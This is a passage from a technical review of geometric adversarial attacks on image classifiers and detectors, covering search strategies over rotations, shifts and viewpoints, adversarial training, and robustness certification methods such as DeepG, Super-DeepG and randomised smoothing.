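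Gaussian splats have made it easier to attack scenes reconstructed from real photographs. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies projected gradient ascent to the colours of the splats, seen from viewpoints chosen in advance, so the attack is again a search over many colours. In one example, after 11 steps, an object detector classified a car as a person with more than 70% confidence.

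Their second attack exploits the fact that a splat can have different colours from different directions. They trained a scene in which a car looks normal from the ground but like road from above. The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of 110 ordinary views but only 2 of 80 overhead views. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) similarly gives objects a misleading appearance within a chosen range of viewing angles. In both cases the attacker picks the angles and then changes how the object looks from them, whereas a pose attack searches for an angle without changing the object.

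Some work searches over the camera and lights without gradients. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered their images with a differentiable renderer but used an evolutionary search, because they considered gradient methods inefficient with few parameters.

### Loss surfaces over viewing angle

Published plots suggest that the loss over viewing angle is uneven, as it is for flat rotations. Alcorn and colleagues mapped Inception-v3's predictions for 15 vehicles as pitch and roll varied, with position and yaw fixed. The classifier was right only in small regions, and it misclassified all 15 vehicles in 83% of the poses. In a separate test, they started from poses it classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The median smallest change that caused an error was about 8 degrees for pitch, 9 for roll and 10 for yaw.

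A map of which poses the classifier gets right and wrong doesn't show whether gradient ascent would get stuck. An attacker who wants any error needs only a small change in pose from most correctly classified poses. But an attacker who wants a particular label, or the highest loss, may have to cross a large region of poses that the classifier already gets wrong in some other way.

The most recent surfaces come from Lou and colleagues, who optimise camouflage for cars in scenes made of Gaussian splats. Their loss is the detector's confidence in the car, so peaks are views where the camouflage fails. They plot it over azimuth (the direction around the car) and pitch, and call the surface "rugged". Three earlier camouflage methods failed in similar regions, which Lou and colleagues attribute to the car's shape and the parts the camouflage doesn't cover.

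The plots average over distances, weather conditions and several detectors. Averaging tends to smooth out peaks that appear under only one set of conditions, so the surface for a single detector and scene is probably rougher. The test pictures are also spaced 20 degrees apart in azimuth and 10 in pitch. If the plots use the same spacing, they can't show the narrow peaks that would trap a search with small steps.

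Ideally, Lou and colleagues would find the worst view for the current camouflage at every training step and improve the camouflage for that view. They call this intractable and say that a search with only a few steps might miss the true maximum. Checking a whole grid of viewpoints would take too long. Their test set covers 720 viewpoints in each of six weather conditions, and rendering them at each of 20,000 training steps would require 14.4 million images for a single weather condition.

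Instead, they divide the possible views and lighting conditions into bins, keep a running average of the loss in each, and sample difficult bins more often. The resulting camouflage reduced average precision across six detectors from 0.61 to 0.07, while the best earlier method reduced it to 0.13.

They also prove that this sampling lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the bound is loose with their settings. With 720 bins, it never falls below 6.5, although no loss can exceed 1. The chance of choosing a bin is proportional to the exponential of its score, so if the scores are confidences between 0 and 1, the program samples the hardest bin at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest. The method therefore gives difficult views more weight but doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst one.

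## What makes gradient search miss less often?

A gradient search can miss the worst case because it starts in the wrong basin, can't leave a low peak, or uses slopes that describe too small a neighbourhood. More starting points make up for a bad start, noise can move a search off a low peak, and smoothing makes the slopes reflect a wider area. Most of the evidence on noise and smoothing comes from image alignment and pose recovery, where the program tries to match a known target picture. Researchers have tried few of these methods in attacks on classifiers.

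### More starting points

Suppose the best basin fills a share s of the allowed set. A random start misses it with probability 1 − s, so the probability that at least one of R random starts lands in it is

$$1-(1-s)^R.$$

In the earlier example with one-pixel stripes, the best of the six basins fills one sixth of the range. Ten starts have an 84% chance of reaching it, and 17 starts have a 95% chance. If the basin filled only 2% of the allowed set, a 95% chance would require 149 starts.

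Restarts take a lot of computation. Ten climbs of 200 steps are equivalent to 4,000 to 6,000 forward passes, which would pay for as many random draws. Which is the better use of the passes depends on how close to the peak the attacker needs to get. Let q be the share of the allowed set that is good enough, for instance because the loss there is within a small margin of the highest. If one climb costs C forward passes, restarts need C/s passes on average to reach the best basin, and random draws need 1/q. Random sampling is therefore cheaper when

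$$q > s/C.$$

With C = 500 and s = 1/6, the threshold is 1/3,000 of the allowed set. For an angle and two shifts, a region of that size spans about 7% of each range, or 4 degrees by 0.4 pixels by 0.4 pixels. With the same compute as restarts, random sampling therefore gets within about 2 degrees and 0.2 pixels of the worst case, which is often close enough. With six parameters, a region of the same relative size spans 26% of every range. Good regions are rarely that wide, so gradients become more useful as the number of parameters grows.

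### Choosing where to start

Seeding, which evaluates many random points and climbs only from the best one, takes less computation than full restarts. In the stripe example, a climb from the best of ten random draws reaches the highest peak about 44% of the time, compared with 17% for a climb from a single draw. With 100 draws, seeding succeeds 91% of the time and takes about 600 passes. That is a higher success rate than ten full climbs achieve, with roughly an eighth as many passes. But this example has only one parameter, and 600 random draws with no climb would come within 0.05 of the highest loss more than 99% of the time.

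Seeding works when points with a high loss tend to lie near high peaks. If the worst case is a narrow spike surrounded by low loss, the best seed will probably be somewhere else.

The clearest test on a classifier is the 3D pose search by Alcorn and colleagues, which chose each starting pose from 300 random ones and then optimised it using gradients estimated by finite differences. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) also uses a population-based search to choose a starting point for a gradient optimiser, but it optimises clothing textures that hide people from detectors.

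Another way to handle many local maxima is to search for several at once. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) looks for camera viewpoints that fool a classifier, using a neural network fitted to photographs to draw the object from new directions. According to Li and colleagues, the method learns a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over viewpoints, so different parts of the mixture can cover different local maxima.

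### Noise that fades

Adding random noise to the parameters can also help a search escape a low peak. Large noise early on can push the search into another basin, and smaller noise later lets it settle. The noise has to match the size of the basins. In the stripe example, neighbouring peaks are one pixel apart, so a search at a peak has to move half a pixel to enter the next basin, and noise of 0.05 pixels would almost never move it that far.

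Laine and colleagues tested this on a cube with differently coloured faces. The program had to find the rotation that reproduced a given picture of the cube. They ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, and added random rotations whose strength fell from 1 to 0.003. In another version, they first searched using random rotations alone, without gradients, then ran Adam from the best pose found.

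| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| *Soft Rasterizer*, best result its developers reported | 63.57° |
| Adam with fading noise | 48.62° |
| Gradient-free search, then Adam | 22.49° |
| The same, with jumps between the cube's symmetrical positions | 2.61° |

Dropping the gradients from the early part of the search more than halved the error. Most of the error in the runs with fading noise came from poses where the cube's outline looked right but the colours were in the wrong places. A small rotation away from such a pose makes the match worse, even if the right pose is 180 degrees away.

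The jumps between symmetrical positions explain the last row. The researchers knew in advance where the false solutions would be, so they could make the search jump directly from one matching outline to another. An attacker rarely knows this about a classifier. In the stripe example, jumps of one pixel would move the search from peak to peak, but the peaks for a rotated photograph are not regularly spaced.

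### Slopes over longer distances

An attacker can also take finite differences over a longer distance h to either side of the current parameter value p:

$$\frac{L(p+h)-L(p-h)}{2h}.$$

The central difference (L(p + h) − L(p − h)) / 2h equals the slope of a smoothed loss, the average of L over the interval from p − h to p + h. The averaging mostly cancels ripples that are short compared with the interval. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on fitting hand models that used differences over long intervals to cope with noise and jumps.

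In the stripe example, h = 0.5 pixels removes the ripple and leaves a slope of 0.1 everywhere, so the climb goes to the limit of 3 pixels. The true loss there is only 0.3, because the stripes are sharp again at a whole-pixel shift. The highest loss, 1.25, is half a pixel to the left, and an ordinary climb from the limit, using the exact gradient, reaches it.

An angle and two shifts need six evaluations per step, which takes two to three times as much computation as backpropagation. For attacks on pixels, where the number of parameters D is large, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes a method that reduces the number of evaluations from 2D to 2 by measuring the slope along a random direction. With three parameters, the reduction is much smaller. Alcorn and colleagues computed differences over very short steps, so their good results are not evidence for longer steps.

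### Linearised multi-sampling

Jiang and colleagues widen the slopes of the picture rather than those of the loss. For each output pixel, their method, linearised multi-sampling, takes these steps:

1. Draw eight extra points around the pixel from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of one output pixel.
2. Apply the current transformation to the pixel and the extra points to find their source positions. Then move the extra positions by another random amount, about one input pixel, so that they don't all fall on the same spot when the transformation zooms in.
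3. Read the brightness at each position by ordinary bilinear sampling.
4. Fit a plane to the brightness values by least squares.
5. Use the slopes of that plane as the pixel's slopes in the chain rule.

For the fit, let each row of a matrix X hold one extra position minus the central one, followed by a 1, and let Y hold the matching differences in brightness. The plane's coefficients are

$$A = (X^{\top}X + \epsilon E)^{-1}X^{\top}Y,$$

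where E is the identity matrix and ε is a small number that keeps the calculation stable when the points nearly line up.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and the source position is halfway between the middle two. The bilinear slope is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 per pixel, although the row gets brighter from left to right. To keep the arithmetic short, put the extra points at the four pixels instead of at eight random places. The best-fitting line then has a slope of

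$$\frac{(-1.5)(-0.25)+(-0.5)(0.05)+(0.5)(-0.05)+(1.5)(0.25)}{1.5^2+0.5^2+0.5^2+1.5^2}=0.14$$

per pixel, which has the right sign for a move of more than a pixel.

The method ran at 67% of the speed of bilinear sampling in the forward pass and 40% in the backward pass. An attack using it would need no extra classifier passes, so the slowdown should matter little for a large network. With only four extra points, the fit became unstable and alignment got worse. Spreading the points more widely let the search succeed from further away but made its final result less accurate.

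On traffic signs, the sampler helped more in a variant of the spatial transformer that makes several small corrections, where it lowered the error from 5.68% to 4.85% at full resolution. On MNIST, both samplers gave an error of 1.4%, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the tie to the lack of texture in the digits. They did not use the method to attack a classifier.

In an attack, a better image gradient could fix only part of the problem, because the classifier's gradient at each pixel would still describe only tiny changes. If the loss is jagged because the classifier's prediction changes with every small shift, a better image gradient won't smooth it. Averaging the loss over nearby angles and shifts addresses both causes, but each extra point requires another run of the classifier.

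### Blurring the pictures

In image alignment, a common remedy is to blur both images. *Locally Orderless Images for Optimization in Differentiable Rendering* (Mehta, Chandraker and Ramamoorthi, 2025) illustrates this with a disc that should move to a target position. If the disc and its target don't overlap, a small move leaves the total pixel error unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Blurring spreads both discs until they overlap, and the gradient then shows which way to move the disc. An image pyramid applies the same idea at several resolutions.

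Blurring can also move the solution. *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance* (2014) notes that the best transformation parameters for smoothed pictures generally differ from those for the originals. *Analysis of Descent-Based Image Registration* (2013) finds that smoothing makes the mismatch between two pictures better behaved as a function of their displacement, but also amplifies the alignment error caused by noise. For electron microscope images, *A Modified Cross Correlation Algorithm for Reference-free Image Alignment of Non-Circular Projections* (2011) therefore looks for an intermediate amount of blur, starting at a quarter of a pixel, and returns to the original images for the last phase.

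Blurring is less certain to help in an attack. A classifier may respond quite differently to blurred and sharp photographs, so blurring the picture doesn't simply smooth the loss. The search could climb towards an angle that fools the classifier only when the picture is blurred.

Mehta and colleagues also found blurring unreliable, because it averages away local detail. Black and white stripes, for example, blur to the same grey as a plain grey surface. They instead record a histogram of the brightness values around each pixel and compare the picture's histograms with the target's. In a test that involved recovering the positions of 256 discs, their method scored 21.6 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the target, compared with 9.6 for an image pyramid. However, the method needs a target picture, which an attacker who only wants a high loss doesn't have.

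They also compared it with averaging over nearby scene parameters, which an attacker could do without a target. Averaging failed on a scene with a small shadow because none of the sampled shadows overlapped the target shadow. An attack would face a similar limit, since averaging can't guide a search to a high peak beyond all the sampled angles and shifts. But sampling nearby poses can reveal a mug's hidden handle, which no comparison of the current picture with its target can do.

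### Adding noise inside the renderer

*Differentiable Rendering with Perturbed Optimizers* (Le Lidec, Laptev and colleagues, 2021) smooths the jumps at the edges of 3D objects by adding random noise inside the renderer. The noise affects which triangles cover a pixel and which one is in front. The average picture over many noisy draws changes gradually as an object moves. The blurred edges of *Soft Rasterizer* correspond to one choice of noise.

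The program lowers the noise when its estimates indicate that less noise would improve the match. Subtracting the result without noise from each noisy result makes the slopes much steadier, so eight draws were enough for stable results. Le Lidec and colleagues also tested their method on a coloured cube and counted a run as solved if the final error was below 10 degrees:

| Initial error | *Soft Rasterizer* | Gaussian noise |
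|---|---|---|
| 20° | 84% | 93% |
| 50° | 75% | 84% |
| 80° | 55% | 67% |

Success still fell sharply as the starting point got worse. Le Lidec and colleagues say stronger noise wouldn't make up for a bad starting point, because it would destroy too much information about the scene. Combining their renderer with a seeded start is an obvious next step. In a classifier attack, though, the noise would smooth only the picture's edges, not the jaggedness of the network itself.

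### A smoother loss can have the wrong maximum

Smoothing removes false peaks, but it also favours broad peaks over narrow ones. Suppose one peak has a loss of 3 across 1 degree, with a loss of 0.5 on either side, and another has a loss of 2 across 10 degrees. Averaged over a 5-degree window centred on each peak, the loss is (1 × 3 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 1 at the narrow peak and 2 at the broad one. Even a perfect search of the smoothed loss would choose the broad peak and miss the worst case.

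An attacker should therefore use the smoothed loss only to find candidates. The program should compute each candidate's loss with the exact transformation, keep the best candidate, and then run ordinary gradient ascent from several candidates. It should also include some random points, because smoothing may have flattened the loss around the worst case. Jiang and colleagues' linearised multi-sampling also changes the picture slightly, which would alter the attack. To avoid this, the program can send the ordinary bilinear picture to the classifier and use the fitted planes only for the gradient.

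### Splitting the allowed set

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes GeoRobust, a program that searches without gradients. It divides the allowed set into boxes and evaluates the classifier at the centre of each. It then splits the boxes that could still contain the worst case, favouring large boxes and boxes where the classifier already does badly at the centre. It eventually splits every box, so the search can't stay on one low peak forever.

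Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on unmodified ImageNet pictures, combining rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. GeoRobust and a grid search both lowered accuracy to 46%, and random sampling lowered it to 49%. With rotation alone, all three lowered it to 58%. GeoRobust's advantage over random sampling was therefore small with few parameters. It took 2.4 seconds per picture for one parameter and 4.5 seconds for four. The comparison didn't include gradient ascent.

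Their convergence guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. It bounds the gap to the worst case by a constant times (T + 1)<sup>−1/n</sup> after T rounds with n parameters. Halving that bound takes about twice as many rounds with one parameter and 16 times as many with four.

Theau and Ducoffe compared GeoRobust with gradient ascent on their runway system, using 100 photographs. Gradient ascent did no better than random search on rotations, and did worse once the attacker could also change the contrast. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, gradient ascent's median position error levelled off at around 500 metres. GeoRobust's error passed the failure threshold of 1,000 metres within 2 seconds.

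They attribute the gap to local optima, but part of it may come from setting the error to a fixed 5,000 metres whenever the network fails to find the runway. The gradient of a constant is zero, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it, so the gradient can't lead a search to these failures. GeoRobust and random search can find them by trying the right angle.

### What researchers have tried on classifiers

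A dash in this table means that no published test seems to exist.

| Remedy | Attacks on classifiers | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Many random starts | Pixel noise | – |
| Seeding, then ascent | 3D pose, with finite differences | Cube pose |
| Fading noise | – | Cube pose |
| Finite differences over long steps | – | Fitting hand models |
| Linearised multi-sampling | – | Alignment, training spatial transformers |
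| Noise inside the renderer | – | Pose and shape recovery |
| Local histograms | – | Scene recovery |
| A distribution over viewpoints | 3D viewpoint | – |
| Splitting the allowed set | Rotation, shift and scaling | Runway position |

For rotations and shifts of a 2D image, the most promising untested remedy is also one of the simplest. It samples random rotations and shifts, then runs gradient ascent from the few with the highest loss. It needs no new sampler, and it doesn't smooth the loss, so it can't favour the wrong peak the way smoothing does.

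### A test with equal budgets

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare attacks fairly, although it tests only attacks on pixels. Its software wraps the classifier and counts every forward and backward pass, including those used for restarts. It stops the attack when the budget of passes runs out and returns the best point found, even if the attack would have returned the last point it tried. Cinà, Rony and colleagues point out that limiting the number of steps wouldn't be enough, because attacks differ in how many passes each step takes.

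A similar test for rotations and shifts could give every method the 775 passes of the grid that Engstrom and colleagues used. If a gradient step counts as three passes, the methods could spend them like this:

| Method | Use of 775 passes |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 775 draws |
| Grid search | 5 × 5 × 31 points |
| One climb | 258 steps |
| Ten climbs | 25 steps each |
| Seeded ascent | 100 draws, then 75 steps from each of the best three |
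| Finite differences | 110 steps, with seven evaluations each |
| Splitting the allowed set | 775 box centres |

Every method should use the same images, classifier, bilinear sampler and border fill. The researchers should choose each method's step size on a separate set of images, because a step size that suits one long run of gradient ascent may not suit ten short ones.

They also need an estimate of the true worst case. Cinà and colleagues get one by combining the best results of all their attacks, and with three parameters the test can add a much finer grid. For each picture, the test should record whether the method fooled the classifier and how far its highest loss fell short of the reference. Running the method with budgets of 10, 100, 775 and 10,000 passes, and again with six parameters instead of three, would show where gradients begin to justify their extra computation. Running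 time needs a separate comparison, because the steps of a climb can't run in parallel.

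## What do missed worst cases do to training and robustness claims?

Researchers use parametric attacks to train classifiers as well as to test them, and an attack that misses the worst case weakens both.

### Training on the point the search returns

Adversarial training looks for the weights w that minimise the loss at the worst allowed transformation, averaged over the training pictures:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p\in P} L\big(f_w(T(x;p)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

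For each picture, the training program first runs an attack, called the inner search. It then transforms the picture with the parameters the attack returns and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result. This update lowers the worst-case loss if the attack found the worst case. Otherwise, it lowers the loss for some other transformation, and the worst-case loss may stay the same or even rise.

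Suppose the worst rotation for a picture is 28 degrees, with a loss of 3, but the search stops at 5 degrees, with a loss of 0.4. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is −0.95 at 28 degrees and −0.33 at 5 degrees. Training on the 5-degree rotation therefore pushes that score up about a third as hard as training on the 28-degree rotation would, and the classifier already gets the 5-degree rotation right.

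Engstrom and colleagues say the main barrier to training against rotations and shifts is the lack of an efficient way to find the worst case. They settled for worst-of-10, which made training take roughly six times as long.

### Gradient ascent against random draws in training

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with each kind of inner search and tested the trained networks with the 775-point grid. Their gradient search took five steps from a random start. The table gives percent accuracy under the grid search, averaged over five training runs.

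| Training pictures | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.9 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| One random rotation and shift | 82.6 | 58.3 | 28.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 87.3 | 69.7 | 37.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 38.2 |

Training with worst-of-10 produced more robust networks than training with gradient search, but only by 0.3 to 3.1 points. The small gap is surprising because the same kind of gradient search barely lowered accuracy when Yang and colleagues used it to test networks.

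Part of the explanation may be that training gives the search many more chances. Training processed 64 pictures in each of 80,000 rounds, so it used each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures about 100 times, with a new random start each time. Even short climbs then cover much of the allowed set. But training on one random rotation and shift offers the same variety of starting points and reached only 58.3%. The five uphill steps added 11 points to that, although steps of the stated size would turn the picture by no more than 1.5 degrees. Apparently, a point slightly uphill from a random one is a much better training example than the random point itself.

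The order reversed when Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different scores to a picture and its transformed version. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent reached 77.8% and worst-of-10 reached 75.9%. Penalizing differences in label probabilities instead gave 78.9% for gradient ascent and 77.3% for worst-of-10.

The two searches also take similar amounts of computation. Five gradient steps take as much as 10 to 15 forward passes, by Baydin and colleagues' estimate, and worst-of-10 takes ten. Doubling the random draws to 20 roughly tripled training time and added less than a point.

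The penalty mattered more than the choice of search. With it, a single random transformation per picture was enough to reach 73.5% on CIFAR-10, more than either search achieved without a penalty. As a theoretical reason, Yang and colleagues prove that if the network can represent every function that ignores the transformations, then any classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss gives the same output for all versions of a picture. The penalty pushes the network directly towards such a classifier, so finding the worst version matters less. The penalised results may be slightly too high, however, because Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by grid accuracy on the test pictures.

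*ART-Point* (2022) also uses gradient ascent as the inner search, in this case to train classifiers of point clouds, which are 3D objects stored as lists of points. Its attack splits each rotation into turns about three axes and adjusts the three angles to increase the loss. Rotating a point cloud needs no resampling, so interpolation can't disturb the gradient. The paper rejects an existing attack partly because it has no access to the classifier's weights, arguing that this would make high losses hard to find. That reasoning fails for 2D images, where worst-of-10 beat gradient ascent without using the weights.

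### Training on flow fields

A grid search is infeasible for flow fields, so gradients are the only practical way to run the inner search. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, also considered stAdv's optimiser too slow to run on every training picture. They took five gradient steps from a random flow field and limited each displacement to 0.3 pixels. Each step changes every displacement by the same distance, in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

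They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Untouched | Flow attack | Pixel noise | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel noise | 85.7 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 11.6 |
| Flow fields | 91.0 | 70.8 | 18.7 | 13.4 |
| Both | 76.4 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 29.6 |

Training on flow fields raised accuracy under the flow attack from 0.1% to 70.8%, 25 points more than training on pixel noise did. It also lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by less than training on pixel noise did. Training on both gave the best protection against the combined attack but lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by 19 points.

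These figures depend on how well the test attack searched, and Zhang and Wang used only their own gradient method for flow fields. They also trained a network on both attacks, using a single attack step per picture. Its accuracy against pixel noise fell as the attacker took more steps, from 88.7% with one step to 64.0% with 20 and 52.7% with 100. Its accuracy against the flow attack was 68.0% with 20 steps. More steps might have lowered that figure too, but they report no longer flow attack on this network.

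The limit of 0.3 pixels is also small. Rotating a 32-pixel picture by about one degree moves a pixel at its edge that far, so the results provide little evidence about rotations of 30 degrees.

### Between an attack and a proof

A failed attack rules out only the transformations it tried, whereas a certificate rules out an error anywhere in the allowed set. For the same classifier, pictures and allowed set, therefore,

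$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If an attack overstated the robustness of every network by the same amount, researchers could still use it to compare training methods. But the size of the error varies. Yang and colleagues tested networks trained with gradient ascent, with and without the penalty on score differences:

| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under grid |
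|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| | Yes | 88.2% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 65.6% | 37.9% |
| | Yes | 66.0% | 52.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack ranks the two networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-100, it makes them look equal, although the grid puts them almost 15 points apart. Someone who relied on the gradient attack would conclude that the penalty was useless.

*TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2021) reports attack and certification results for the same classifiers, on 500 pictures from each dataset. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, the certificate covered 63.6% of the pictures, and a random attack left accuracy at 69.2%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures, so only 5.6% of the pictures are in doubt. On ImageNet, the range is 30.4% to 37.8%. Stronger attacks, including one that used gradients, lowered accuracy no further than the random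 attack in either case.

### From a grid to a guarantee

A grid search can prove robustness if we also know how fast the classifier's output can change between grid points. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so the classifier is right whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is at least 0.30 at every tested angle and changes by at most 0.5 per degree.

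If the tested angles are 1 degree apart, no angle is more than half a degree from a tested one. The margin is then at least

$$0.30 - 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.05$$

everywhere, and no angle in the range can fool the classifier. If the tested angles are 2 degrees apart, the nearest one can be a full degree away, and the bound becomes 0.30 − 0.5 = −0.20. The classifier may still be right at every angle, but the grid no longer proves it. Any spacing below 1.2 degrees would be enough.

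More parameters make the proof harder. Engstrom and colleagues use a grid with angles 2 degrees apart and shifts 1.5 pixels apart, so a transform can be up to 1 degree and 0.75 pixels in each direction from the nearest grid point. If the margin could change by 0.5 per degree and 0.5 per pixel in each direction, it could fall by 0.5 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 1.25 between grid points.

The limit of 0.5 per degree is hard to establish. Measuring the slope at many angles doesn't prove it, because a steeper stretch may lie between them. Finding the steepest slope is also a search for a worst case, with the same risk of missing it. A limit that holds for the whole network is usually too loose to be useful, so certificates often start with the pixels, whose behaviour under a rotation is much simpler.

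### How DeepG bounds a rotated picture

DeepG, a system by Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, computes limits on every pixel of the transformed picture. For a rotation, it divides the range of angles into short intervals and repeats three steps in each:

1. It rotates the picture by several sampled angles. For each pixel, it fits a straight line that lies below all the sampled values, with the smallest possible average gap, and another line above them.
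2. It computes a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. It uses this limit to move the lines outward until they hold for every angle in the interval, including those it didn't sample.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.30, 0.42 and 0.50 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The best lower line is 0.30 + 0.10θ, with θ in degrees. It touches the first and last values and passes 0.02 below the middle one. But the pixel's value could fall below the line at angles between these three.

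The limit in the second step comes from the same sampling slopes that gradient ascent uses. If the pixel's source position is 12 pixels from the centre and neighbouring pixels along its path differ by at most 0.6, the pixel's value can change by at most 12 × 0.6 × √2 ≈ 10.2 per radian, or 0.18 per degree. The line rises by 0.10 per degree, so the gap changes by at most 0.28 per degree.

In the third step, the program divides the interval into 20 pieces, each 0.1 degrees wide, and measures the gap at the middle of each. Suppose the lowest value is −0.005, so the pixel dips slightly below the line. No angle is more than 0.05 degrees from the middle of a piece, so the gap is never lower than −0.005 − 0.28 × 0.05 = −0.019. Lowering the line by 0.019 gives a bound that holds for the whole interval. With only four pieces and the same lowest value, the program would have to lower the line by 0.075.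 DeepG saves work by repeatedly splitting only the piece with the lowest bound.

A verifier then propagates the bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, the classifier is right for all angles in the interval. The picture gets a certificate if this condition holds for every interval.

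The sloping lines tie all the pixels to the same angle. If the program gave each pixel only a lowest and a highest value, the verifier would also have to allow for pictures in which one pixel looks as it does at 0 degrees and its neighbour as it does at 2 degrees. The lines exclude many of these impossible pictures but not all of them, which is one reason a safe picture can fail to get a certificate.

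DeepG bounds the pixel values that the program produces, so its bounds include the effects of bilinear sampling. The certificate therefore holds only for that interpolation method and the border fill the program uses.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and refines the pieces one at a time. Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, reformulates both steps for graphics processors. The best lower line always touches at least one sampled value, since otherwise raising it would shrink the gap. Super-DeepG therefore uses a simple formula to compute the best line through each sample in turn and keeps the best result, processing all pixels at once. It also divides each interval into equal pieces from the start, so it can check them all in parallel.

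The largest speed-up was on MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, where the time per digit fell from 210.72 seconds with DeepG to 0.40 with Super-DeepG, a factor of 526. Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on a 20-core CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in its original tests.

The networks are small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10 and five for TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 labels). In each network, two ordinary layers follow the convolutional ones. The results below are for the first 100 test images of each dataset.

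| Dataset | Allowed set | Correct when untouched | Certified | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| MNIST | Shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s |

For the rotated digits, the certificates prove that no allowed rotation fools the network on any of the 98 digits, out of 100, that it classified correctly before rotation. For TinyImageNet, the true figure could be between 18% and 59%. Cohen and colleagues report no attack on these networks, although a grid search over angles would take little computation and could lower the upper figure.

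A low certified rate can also reflect a weak proof method. On the same CIFAR-10 network and pictures, an older tool built for speed never certified more than 23%, however finely Cohen and colleagues divided the range. Even Super-DeepG's rate depends on the width of the intervals. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits with 6-degree intervals and 98% with 1-degree intervals.

More flexible bounds can partly replace narrow intervals. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound each pixel with several line segments instead of one. Cohen and colleagues report that this method certified 91% of the digits with 6-degree intervals but took 28.3 seconds per digit.

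None of these results covers rotations and shifts together. Super-DeepG used 60 intervals for the rotated digits and boxes of 0.2 by 0.2 pixels for the shifted ones. Covering all the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues allow with boxes of that size would take 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 boxes per picture. If each took as long as a box in the shift experiment, one digit would take about 12 minutes. The true time would probably be longer, because the number of pieces within each box would multiply too. Adding parameters is therefore as much of a problem for these certificates as for grid search.

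*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends this kind of certificate to the changes in perspective caused by camera movement. For tilts of up to 5 degrees in either direction, the method certified 5% of cases on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photos, it certified none for any of six camera movements. The paper treats this as evidence that the networks aren't robust, but 178 of the traffic-sign runs hit the time limit, and an unfinished proof doesn't show that the network makes an error.

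### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it works with much larger networks. It replaces the classifier with a vote over many random copies of the picture. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* applies this to rotations by turning each copy through a random angle with standard deviation σ. If the winning label gets a share of at least p<sub>A</sub> of the votes, and every other label at most p<sub>B</sub>, no rotation smaller than

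$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 30 degrees and shares of 90% and 10%, the limit is 38 degrees. With shares of 70% and 30%, it is 16 degrees.

The formula assumes that two rotations in a row equal one larger rotation, but interpolation makes the results differ. The method therefore adds a second vote, in which the classifier votes over versions of each rotated copy with random pixel noise. This makes its answer resistant to pixel changes up to the size of the interpolation error. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the method certified 90% of the pictures on MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet.

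The ImageNet figure comes with a weaker guarantee. Computing the largest interpolation error over all angles took too long for large pictures, so the researchers used the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that the resulting certificates formally hold only against random attacks. An attacker who searched for the angle with the largest error might get past the certificates, because ten random angles can miss the worst case.

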